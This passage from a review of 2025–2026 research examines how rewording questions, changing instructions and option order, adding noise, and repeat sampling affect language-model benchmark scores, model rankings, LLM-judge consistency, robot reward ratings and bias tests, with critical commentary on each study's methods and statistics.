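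A few paraphrases that change a question's meaning are enough to produce a typical published drop in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly and is unaffected by wording. If 5% of the paraphrases ask something different and the model's answers to those are all marked wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 85.5%. The drop is larger for scores that count a question as correct only if every paraphrase is answered correctly. With five paraphrases per question and errors scattered at random, 23% of the questions have at least one faulty paraphrase, so even a perfect model could not score above 77%.

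Alkaeed and colleagues check whether a paraphrase preserves the original meaning with an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They keep a paraphrase only if each text implies the other, and then add checks by a judge model and a clinical expert. They explain that comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, fails in medicine because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score.

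Golsefid required only that the altered text imply the original, not the reverse. This suits problems padded with irrelevant sentences, because the padded version contains everything in the original and more. For paraphrases, it would let through versions with added information, so she also had a judge model compare the content. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. She leaves a comparison with human annotators to future work.

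Faghih and colleagues filtered paraphrases more strictly, first discarding those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then applying a judge model and a two-way entailment check. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also written the paraphrases, so it could misread a question the same way both times. The separate entailment classifier and a human check of about 1,250 pairs offer some protection against this. In the human check, annotators agreed that the questions matched in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

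Lunardi and colleagues have weaker evidence that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They point out that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, with the curves for one, two, three or more paraphrases in the expected order. But this order is guaranteed, since adding an answer can never reduce the number of distinct ones. They also found the same average accuracy, 0.54, on the first and fifth paraphrases, which shows that the two sets were equally hard, but not that either kept the meaning. Their prompt told the paraphrasing model to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark where the task is to choose how a passage continues. They plan manual checks.

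The main experiments differ in what they changed and how they checked it. The table includes the workplace benchmark from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (2026), by Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow.

| Study | Models | Material | Changes | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalbandyan and colleagues | 9 | MMLU-Pro, AGIEval, MATH | Instruction, option order, random seed | Questions kept their wording |
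| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | About 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks | Five paraphrases per question | Indirect |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | 11 | Four tasks built from 420 IT problems | Spelling, tone, order, format, language | Experts reviewed translated prompts, but not translated case details |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | MMLU (15,858 questions), SQuAD (1,000), AMEGA (135) | Synonyms or grammar | Instructions to the rewriting model |
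| Faghih and colleagues | 13 | 2,781 questions from four benchmarks | Filtered paraphrases | Judge model, two-way entailment, human sample |
| Golsefid | 4 | 100 school mathematics problems | Seven types of perturbation | Judge model, one-way entailment for some types |

### Rewording the question

Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more than changing the grammar did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.64. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for grammatical changes. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases graded out of 50, scores fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points, respectively. They conclude that models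 depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure.

An example from the study suggests another explanation for the MMLU result, which is that the rewording changed technical terms needed to recognize the right answer. The question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes another technical term, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A person who knows the theory well might also hesitate. The prompt had asked the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but here it didn't, and the study describes no later check that would have caught this. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer text alone, the loss was less than half as large, although the tasks differ in other ways.

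If synonyms made some of the MMLU questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess among four options, each model would lose about the same share of its accuracy above the 25% chance level. The 18 models that scored over 60% on the original questions lost about 15% to 24% of their above-chance accuracy. Unanswerable questions could therefore account for a large part of the loss in all of these models, but probably not for the differences between them.

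The same calculation affects a claim about model size. Kostić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss of accuracy on MMLU, and conclude that larger models can be more fragile. But the smallest models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points. Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-235B lost similar amounts, 9.7 and 9.4 points, but these were 24% and 16% of their accuracy above chance, so the larger model was more robust by this measure.

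Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the questions and kept the answer options unchanged. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of a question (the original and five paraphrases) for about 70–85% of questions. To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings for each benchmark. With the original MMLU wording, 28 of the 34 models scored above the usual range for these mixtures, five scored within it and one scored below it. One possible reason is that models had seen the original questions during training. The researchers looked for a link with the age of the benchmark, but the correlation was weak (−0.33), not significant and based on only six benchmarks.

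They also found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate, and they could not fully explain this. One reason may be that some weak models choose the same option number for every question. Such a model is perfectly consistent and cannot lose accuracy when the question changes. Four of the weakest models have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%), which would happen if all four always chose the same option number.

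Faghih and colleagues, whose filtering was the most thorough, found that accuracy changed little but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's majority result was within 0.1 points of its original accuracy, yet the majority label differed from the original on 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% of the questions received at least two different labels. The instability was smaller on mathematics, with corresponding figures of 3.1% and 15.1% on GSM8K.

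Faulty paraphrases may have affected even these results. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, although their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. Annotators rejected between 2% and 8% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark, so changes of meaning could account for part of the drop. Taking the majority result across paraphrases removes most of the loss. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings, 89.7% on average and 93.6% by majority. Either one faulty paraphrase per question or occasional random mistakes would produce this pattern, because the correct answers would outvote the wrong ones. The researchers report that a stricter check with several judge models did not change their conclusions.

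They also tested a remedy in which the model paraphrases a question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but most of them also gave far more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

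### Rewording the instruction

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024) reported the best-known figure in this literature: trivial formatting changes, such as a different separator or different spacing, could move accuracy by up to 76 points. Researchers still cite this figure as if it described language models in general, although it was the largest swing on a single task and the models are now several generations old.

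Nalbandyan and colleagues found smaller ranges with their ten instructions. Depending on the model, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question), 1.5 to 10.6 points on AGIEval (also multiple-choice), and 2 to 7.9 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH. In their abstract, they give the MMLU-Pro figure as up to 10%. These ranges leave out one instruction, which began by telling the model to reply with only a single letter and sharply lowered every model's accuracy on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The instruction may have stopped models from working through the problem first, though Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop a curious phenomenon.

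The remaining instructions have a milder version of the same problem, since some ask for step-by-step reasoning and others don't. This changes what the model has to do, so part of the range measures how much reasoning helps. A cleaner test of wording would ask for reasoning in all of the instructions or in none of them.

The order of the options mattered about as much. The researchers moved the correct answer to A for every question, then to B, and so on. This is a harsher test than random shuffling because any preference for one letter helps or hurts on every question. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 4 to 13.5 points. On AGIEval, most models' accuracy varied by 2 to 7.5 points, but Mistral Nemo 12B's varied by 29.2.

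In their third test, they kept the input the same and ran each question five times at temperature 0.7 with different random seeds. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points, but two runs gave the same answer 54.4% of the time.

### Noise, distraction and changes of layout

Golsefid applied several types of perturbation to the same 100 problems, which makes their effects easier to compare. The table gives her Stability score, the weighted accuracy described earlier, except in the first row, which gives ordinary accuracy on the unaltered problems.

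| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling and word noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

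Noise seriously harmed only phi4-mini, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Noise, formatting changes and paraphrasing hardly affected the two strongest models' scores, and most of their differences from the first row are too small to interpret with 100 underlying problems. Conflicting instructions, such as an added sentence telling the model to ignore part of the task, lowered every model's score. These tests measure something different from typo tests, though, because the score depends on which instruction the model follows.

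Her overall accuracy curves look much worse. At the highest severity level, o4-mini falls from 0.98 to 0.65 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.94 to 0.46. Much of the drop comes from a seventh type of test, in which she made the problem unanswerable and the correct response was to point this out. At the highest level, these problems rest on an impossible premise, and the three models other than phi4-mini handled only 7–8% of them correctly. This is an important weakness, but it is unrelated to noisy input, and averaging this test with the others makes the models look far more sensitive to noise than they are.

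Bogavelli and colleagues tested longer tasks, including summaries of customer-support chats and answers based on company documents. A judge model, GPT-4.1, compared the responses to the original and altered inputs. A pair of responses counted against the model if the content differed and at least one quality rating changed, up or down. The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of such pairs, so a score of 85 means that 15% of pairs changed in this way, not that quality fell by 15%.

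They also sent identical prompts twice, which gives a baseline.

| Change | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical prompt) | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone, paraphrase | 85.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| Output format | 84.0 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Input and output in different languages | 82.1 | 90.6 | 53.4 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 | 57.0 |
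| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 | 63.3 |

With minor changes to the text, 9.3% of GPT-5.2's pairs counted against it, but so did 6.7% of its baseline pairs, in which the prompts were identical. Over two-thirds of its apparent sensitivity is therefore present without any change to the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 23.8% and 7.2%, so most of the effect comes from the altered input.

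Some averages come from runs that varied widely. When the order of the prompt changed, GPT-OSS 120B scored 73.0 with a standard deviation of 20.9 over five runs, so its rank on this test means little. A model could also do well overall but poorly on one format. Ministral 3 8B came third overall with 89.4, ahead of several larger models, but scored only 58.0 when it had to produce YAML, a common format for structured data.

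### Whether rankings stay the same

Perturbations matter for choosing between models only if some models lose more accuracy than others. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely preserved when questions are paraphrased, while Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle. Both groups use Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order after the change minus the share whose order reverses. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

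Lunardi and colleagues report values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues found the following:

| Benchmark | Tau after synonyms | Lower end of 95% interval | Tau after grammatical changes | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two studies agree on MMLU, the only benchmark they share. The MMLU ranking remained stable even in the synonym test, which caused the largest accuracy losses in the experiment. The disagreement is about SQuAD and AMEGA, which the 34-model study did not use, and partly about what counts as stable. Kostić and colleagues set a threshold of 0.9 for strict agreement and required the confidence interval to exceed it too. The SQuAD ranking failed after synonym substitution despite a tau of 0.93, which Lunardi and colleagues would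 have counted as stable. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.93 means that about nine pairs changed order, and 0.87 means that about sixteen did.

The methods also make different results more likely. Lunardi and colleagues compared the original ranking with one based on the median of their 1,000 mixtures, which reduces the effect of any single paraphrase. The mixtures also included some questions in their original wording. Kostić and colleagues compared the original with one altered version of the benchmark, so the quirks of that version can still affect the comparison.

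How close the models' scores are before any change may matter more than either. Lunardi and colleagues tested models with average accuracies from 24% to 87%, and paraphrasing is unlikely to reverse a gap of 40 points. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place after words were replaced with synonyms. Before any change, four other models were within 0.4 points below it on one of the three SQuAD measures, the similarity in meaning between an answer and the reference.

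Such close rankings would shift somewhat with a new set of unaltered questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 points on 15,858 questions and 1.3 points on 1,000. AMEGA has only 135 questions and uses an automatic evaluator whose grades can also vary. Kostić and colleagues attribute the instability to more complex tasks, but their SQuAD and AMEGA tests are also much smaller than MMLU. To separate these explanations, they would have to show that rewording changes the ranking more than a new sample or a repeated run does.

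Changing the instruction may disrupt model rankings more than rewording individual questions. According to Kostić and colleagues, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) showed that paraphrasing the task instruction alone can reverse the order of models. When each question is paraphrased separately, wordings that help a model and wordings that hurt it partly cancel out over thousands of questions. But all the questions share one instruction, so if a model handles that instruction badly, its score can fall throughout the test. The order of the answer options can have a similar effect. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 405B led Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro by 1 point or by 12, depending on the position of the correct answer.

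Rewording is therefore fairly unlikely to change a published ranking when the models' scores are far apart and the benchmark is large. It is much more likely to overturn a lead of a point or two measured with one instruction.

### An adversarial prompt that can raise accuracy

Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang (2026) report in *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* that some compact models became more accurate under an "adversarial" prompt while their behaviour became less stable, which they call the Adversarial Compensation Effect. They gave five models 135 multiple-choice questions, 45 each from MMLU, HellaSwag and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. They used three prompt styles, with five repeats of each. One asked for a direct answer and a brief explanation, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the adversarial one warned the model that its reasoning might be flawed and that the question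 might be misleading.

A panel of the same five models rated each response from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and originality. Under the unusual definition of stability used here, a model is unstable if the ratings of its responses vary widely or if it agrees less with the other models. A model could therefore become less stable while choosing the same option every time.

Accuracy may have risen because the adversarial prompt also asked the model to number its reasoning steps and question every assumption, which the direct prompt did not. Step-by-step reasoning often improves accuracy, most of all for a small model that answers too quickly. The adversarial prompt also added a fifth option, E, to choose if none of the others was fully correct. The benchmark's answer was always one of the original four, so choosing E counted as an error, and the extra option gave the models another way to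 differ from one another. Testing the effect of the warning itself would require two prompts that both ask for reasoning and offer the same options, with the warning in only one.

The finding still matters for composite scores because, if accuracy rises while stability falls, a score that combines them can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the weights.

### Which models the results cover

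The publication dates of these papers can make their results seem more current than they are. In August 2026, Golsefid published results for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and phi4-mini, which are all older and mostly small or low-cost models. Faghih and colleagues published in July 2026 and tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. The most recent large model in any of the seven experiments is the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, in the ServiceNow benchmark. None of the experiments covers a model released in 2026, so they provide no direct evidence about models from the second half of that year.

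Extrapolating from older models is risky because some effects depend on the model generation. Lunardi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. For most of the models that could do this reliably, accuracy rose by less than 3%, and the consistency of their answers across paraphrases fell by about 7%. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the built-in reasoning mode of six Qwen 3 models, both accuracy and consistency improved. Larger models in the family were also more consistent. Newer models may well be more stable because of built-in reasoning and larger size, but even in reasoning mode the Qwen models changed some of their answers when the wording changed.

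## Experiments that separate wording effects from repeat noise and scoring errors

Repeat noise can account for much of an apparent wording effect, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the ServiceNow benchmark. Most of the other experiments did not repeat identical prompts as a baseline, so some of the variation they measured might have appeared without any rewording.

### Judging each item twice under each wording

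Bellibatlu and colleagues built this baseline into the design of JudgeSense, which tests 25 judge models on 880 items. The items come from existing collections that people had already labelled, and they form four tasks:

- Factuality (250 items): decide whether a statement is true.
- Coherence (250 items): rate how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5.
- Relevance (250 items): choose which of two medical passages better answers a query.
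- Preference (130 items): choose the better of two chatbot replies.

Only the instruction changes, never the item. One factuality instruction is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each task has five such instructions, and each item uses two of them, wordings A and B. From two verdicts under each wording, the researchers calculate:

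1. the repeat agreement, averaged over the two wordings;
2. the paraphrase agreement, which is the share of items with the same verdict under A and B;
3. the effect of wording, which is the paraphrase agreement minus the repeat agreement.

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same factuality verdict on every repeat, but its verdicts under the two wordings matched on only 95.6% of the items. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points (0.956 − 1.000 = −0.044).

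The table gives averages over judges, with standard errors that treat judges from the same vendor as related. The number of judges varies because the researchers left out results with too much repeat noise.

| Task | Judges | Average effect | Standard error | p-value against a loss of 0.02 | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | 0.026 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |
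| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

All four averages differ significantly from zero, but that is weak evidence of a meaningful effect. Suppose a judge gives label *k* with probability pₖ under wording A and qₖ under wording B. Verdicts under different wordings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ. Repeated verdicts agree with probability Σ pₖ² under A and Σ qₖ² under B. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives:

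expected effect = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

A square cannot be negative, so the expected effect is below zero whenever the two wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities. A large enough study would always find an effect, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ask whether the loss is greater than 0.02, which they treat as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results and point out that only coherence would have passed a threshold of 0.05.

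Each p-value is the probability of finding a loss at least this large if the true loss were exactly 0.02. The researchers label their p-values as corrected for running four tests, but the values match an uncorrected calculation from the averages and standard errors. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, which gives the last column above. After this correction, only coherence and factuality stay below the usual limit of 0.05. The true losses on preference and relevance may also exceed 0.02, but the study cannot establish that.

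Coherence has the largest effect partly because it uses a five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its verdict than a choice between two answers. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) shrank the average effect from −0.181 to −0.074, or from three times the factuality effect to about 1.3 times. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. In the two-answer tasks, a judge's confidence in an answer can fall sharply without the answer changing, so the smaller effects there may understate the instability.

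The results also depend on the two instructions in each pair asking for the same thing. An automatic check confirmed that they request the same labels and that YES never switches meaning, but nobody independently judged whether the wordings are equivalent. Some pairs differ slightly in meaning. For example, one instruction asks which response is "better" and the other asks which is "of higher quality". There are only ten pairs per task, so readers can inspect all forty pairs, which would be impractical with thousands of paraphrases.

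### How noise can hide a wording effect

Subtracting the repeat agreement can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. The three judges had similar paraphrase agreement on the coherence task but very different wording effects.

| Judge | Paraphrase agreement | Repeat agreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3-8b | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| glm-5.2 | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |

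Llama3-8b is about six times as sensitive to wording as glm-5.2 by the subtracted score. Yet two researchers who used different wordings would get matching verdicts more often from llama3-8b. This is because glm-5.2 already gives different verdicts on a third of identical requests, which leaves less agreement for rewording to reduce. All three judges ran at temperature zero, which evidently did not make glm-5.2 or the third judge repeatable.

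The formula shows how much noise can shrink the score. Suppose a judge has a 51% probability of answering YES under wording A and a 49% probability under wording B. If the software always takes the more likely answer, the judge outputs YES every time under A and NO every time under B, which gives the largest possible effect, −1, for that item. If the software draws answers at random according to these same probabilities, the expected effect is −½ (0.02² + 0.02²), or −0.0004.

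Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90. They set this limit after a pilot run in which a wrong decoding setting lowered the repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The rule excludes 11 of the 98 results, each of which is for one judge on one task. Six of the 11 are for coherence, including those of every judge from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so the headline coherence figure covers neither vendor.

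The researchers acknowledge that this rule is not neutral, because repeat agreement is also part of the score. Including all the judges changes the coherence effect from −0.181 to −0.158, the relevance effect from −0.034 to −0.039, and the preference effect from −0.045 to −0.042. The factuality effect stays the same. The rule therefore makes the largest effect larger and the smallest effect smaller, which favours the study's main finding, but the conclusions hold with or without it.

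The six coherence results below the limit have an average effect of only −0.084. Noise may have hidden part of the effect in these judges, or they may be less sensitive to wording, and we cannot tell which from these data. The same uncertainty applies just above the limit, because gemini-3.7-flash (−0.062) and kimi-k3 (−0.072) have both the smallest effects and the lowest repeat agreement (0.902 and 0.904) of the 19 judges that count for coherence. By paraphrase agreement alone, mistral-medium would rank first with 0.892, ahead of gemini-3.7-flash with 0.840.

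A further test kept the same judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and changed only how the researchers accessed it. They ran it both directly and through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, paraphrase agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560 in the harness, but repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured wording effect, which is paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement, therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, although the judge had become less consistent on both measures. Across the four tasks, the harness reduced the measured effect by 40% to 86%.

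For this reason, a subtracted score is hard to interpret without the two agreement rates behind it. Paraphrase agreement shows how often people who use different wordings get the same verdict, while the subtracted score shows how much of the disagreement comes from wording under a particular set-up. Small differences between judges also need caution, because for 36 of the 87 remaining results, the measurements were too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one reported.

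### Errors in the first version of the benchmark

The current JudgeSense replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. That version had only 75 items, which they had described as coming from published benchmarks but which were written directly into the program code. The correct answer came first in every two-way comparison, so a judge that always chose A would have scored perfectly on both accuracy and stability. Most judges did get a stability score of exactly 1.

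The factuality task had a different fault. Most of its instructions asked whether a response was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors, so YES meant the opposite. A judge that answered both questions correctly would be counted as having changed its verdict. The resulting flip rate was almost identical for every judge, which led the researchers to suspect the benchmark instead of the models.

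The first version also tested three judges from a single vendor and concluded that the task matters more for stability than the choice of judge. The researchers withdrew this claim after testing 25 judges. The earlier result mainly showed that three related models behave alike. In the larger test, the most and least sensitive judges differ by 0.270 on coherence, while a typical judge's results differ by 0.146 across the four tasks.

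Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new errors. The program assigned pairs of instructions in a fixed rotation while alternating between true and false statements. The two patterns lined up, so the answer was predictable from the instructions alone. Some chatbot replies also appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a judge that treated each reply consistently would have been wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

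Checking how well simple rules score without using the meaning of the text revealed these errors. In the current version, always choosing A scores 50.0% on both two-way tasks because every pair appears in both orders. Choosing the longer text scores 48.2% on relevance and 50.8% on preference. Choosing the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54.0%, which is within the range expected from chance.

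### Repeat noise in scores for robots

Wording effects can also be much larger than repeat noise. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that use images to rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5. Engineers can use such ratings as rewards when training robots. In one case, the same attempt to put a radish in a pink bowl got a 1 under one wording of the goal and a 5 under another.

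To measure repeat noise, the researchers sent each of 300 combinations of an attempt and an instruction to the same model ten times. Averaged over seven models, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.09 for repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases. A standard deviation of 0.09 would arise, for example, if one of the ten ratings differed by one point in 30% of the combinations and all ten were identical in the rest. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance from repeat noise is only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases.

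| Model | Standard deviation, across paraphrases | Standard deviation, same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Average of all seven models | 0.52 | 0.09 |

RoboReward-8B, a model trained to rate robots, ran with greedy decoding and gave the same rating every time a prompt was repeated. Its ratings still varied with the wording, so sampling noise cannot explain that variation. The other models were fairly repeatable even at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, while some of the JudgeSense judges gave different verdicts a third of the time at temperature zero. This suggests that temperature alone is a poor predictor of repeat noise.

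Changes in meaning are also unlikely to explain most of the variation. Jeung and colleagues used three models to check each paraphrase and discarded it if any model flagged a difference in meaning, such as "drop the apple" for "place the apple". Human annotators checked a sample and objected to only one of the 169 paraphrases in it that the filter had kept.

The study's main measure is the share of attempts that got both a failing rating (1 or 2) and a passing rating (4 or 5) across the paraphrases. It ranged from 3.4% to 60.7%, depending on the model and the type of rewording. This measure has no repeat baseline of its own. The researchers could create one by sending a single wording as many times as there are paraphrases and counting how often an attempt gets both kinds of rating. The low standard deviation suggests that this would be rare, but it doesn't give the rate.

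### Comparing a targeted edit with a harmless one

Researchers often test for bias by changing one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and checking whether the answer changes. A repeat baseline can show that the edit changed the answer, but this isn't enough to show bias, because any other edit might have had the same effect.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, add a control in which the edit should make no difference:

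1. They swap the gendered words in a medical case and calculate what share of the tokens changed.
2. They ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original case without altering its meaning, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. They compare how much the model's answers move after each edit.

In one 58-token case, switching the patient's gender changes a single token. The matching harmless edit also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache". Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. In a test with 100 cases, changing 5% of the tokens flipped 5–6% of the answers to two of the three questions, while changing 60% flipped 13–14%.

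An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 919 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, excluding those where the patient's gender was medically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and harmless paraphrasing changed 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 points is about seven questions and is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

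The abstract gives only this result, but a larger DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters behaved differently. Its answers changed less often overall. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of them and paraphrases changed 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The paraphrase control therefore removes the evidence for a specific gender effect in one model and leaves a small effect in the other.

The paper that introduced the MedPerturb benchmark reported that language models react more than human experts do to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues then reanalysed the benchmark, testing two Llama 3.1 models on 100 cases with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swapped gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. For each model and question, they compared each edit with the harmless paraphrases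 on five measures of change, giving 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests, and all five were for the colourful-language edit on the smaller model.

These 120 tests aren't independent, because they apply five measures to each of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant results come from just two of those combinations. Three of the measures, including the flip rate, had little power to detect moderate effects in the researchers' simulations. One question was especially uninformative because the smaller model answered yes to it in 99 of the 100 original cases. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for a gender effect was much weaker than it had seemed, but doesn't rule one out.

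The control was also less exact for the style edits than for the gender edits, where 98% of the paraphrases matched the target. Making a message uncertain or colourful often changed more than half of its tokens, and GPT-5.2 could not always rewrite the original that extensively without altering its meaning. Of the 196 paraphrases that needed to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within half a percentage point of the target, and the others changed too little. Because those paraphrases were smaller edits than they should have been, a style edit could more easily look significant. This strengthens the negative results but makes the five positive ones less certain.

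In a separate analysis, the researchers drew ten answers to each prompt and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations. For 12 of those 14, however, none of the five measures showed a significantly larger change than the harmless paraphrases produced. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the different statistics used in the two analyses. Even so, many edits that have a real effect on a model's answers may have no more effect than ordinary rewording, which a comparison with repeated sampling alone would miss.

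Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect an effect that was certain to exist. They swapped the patient's gender again and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after paraphrasing. As expected, making the patient one year older had almost no effect on that answer.

The method also detected gender bias in two Qwen3 models, which had to decide whether the person in each short biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse", by about 0.5. For an undecided model, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were usually so confident that their answers rarely changed, and gender swaps flipped only 0.6 to 0.7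 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. A stability score based on flipped answers would therefore have missed almost all of this consistent bias.

This bias was so easy to detect because changing a person to female consistently moved the model's answer towards "nurse". Paraphrases may move the answer either way, so their effects tend to cancel out over thousands of biographies. Most of the method's other tests compare only the size of the movements. If paraphrases move the log-odds up or down by one unit at random and a change of race always moves them up by one, these tests will find no difference. Yet only the change of race alters the average decision.

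This limits another of the study's negative results, which comes from a reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people described by age, race and gender. In the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic changes was statistically significant when compared with paraphrasing. But these tests ignored the direction of the shifts, so they don't show whether race shifted decisions more consistently in one direction than rewording did.

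Any such comparison also depends on the paraphrases preserving the meaning of the original. Yang and colleagues note that even small changes to a medical case can alter its emphasis or how reliable the patient seems. If the paraphrases changed the meaning, they would produce larger shifts, and a real effect of gender would be harder to detect.

### How much sensitivity comes from scoring

Repeat and paraphrase baselines cannot correct for a scoring script that misreads one style of reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and co-workers, 2025) criticizes rigid matching and scoring by the probabilities of fixed answer texts for this reason. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, it also finds that scores vary less between prompts when a judge model grades the replies.

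Scoring by probabilities can go wrong because the script only compares how likely the model is to produce texts such as "nitrogen" and "oxygen", without generating a reply. If a new wording makes the model more likely to begin with "The main gas is", the probability that its reply begins with "nitrogen" will fall, even if the model is just as likely to give nitrogen as its answer.

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five compact models 150 questions at temperature zero, each in its original form and five reworded versions. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often replied to the reworded versions in conversational prose. A script that required an exact match then misjudged these replies.

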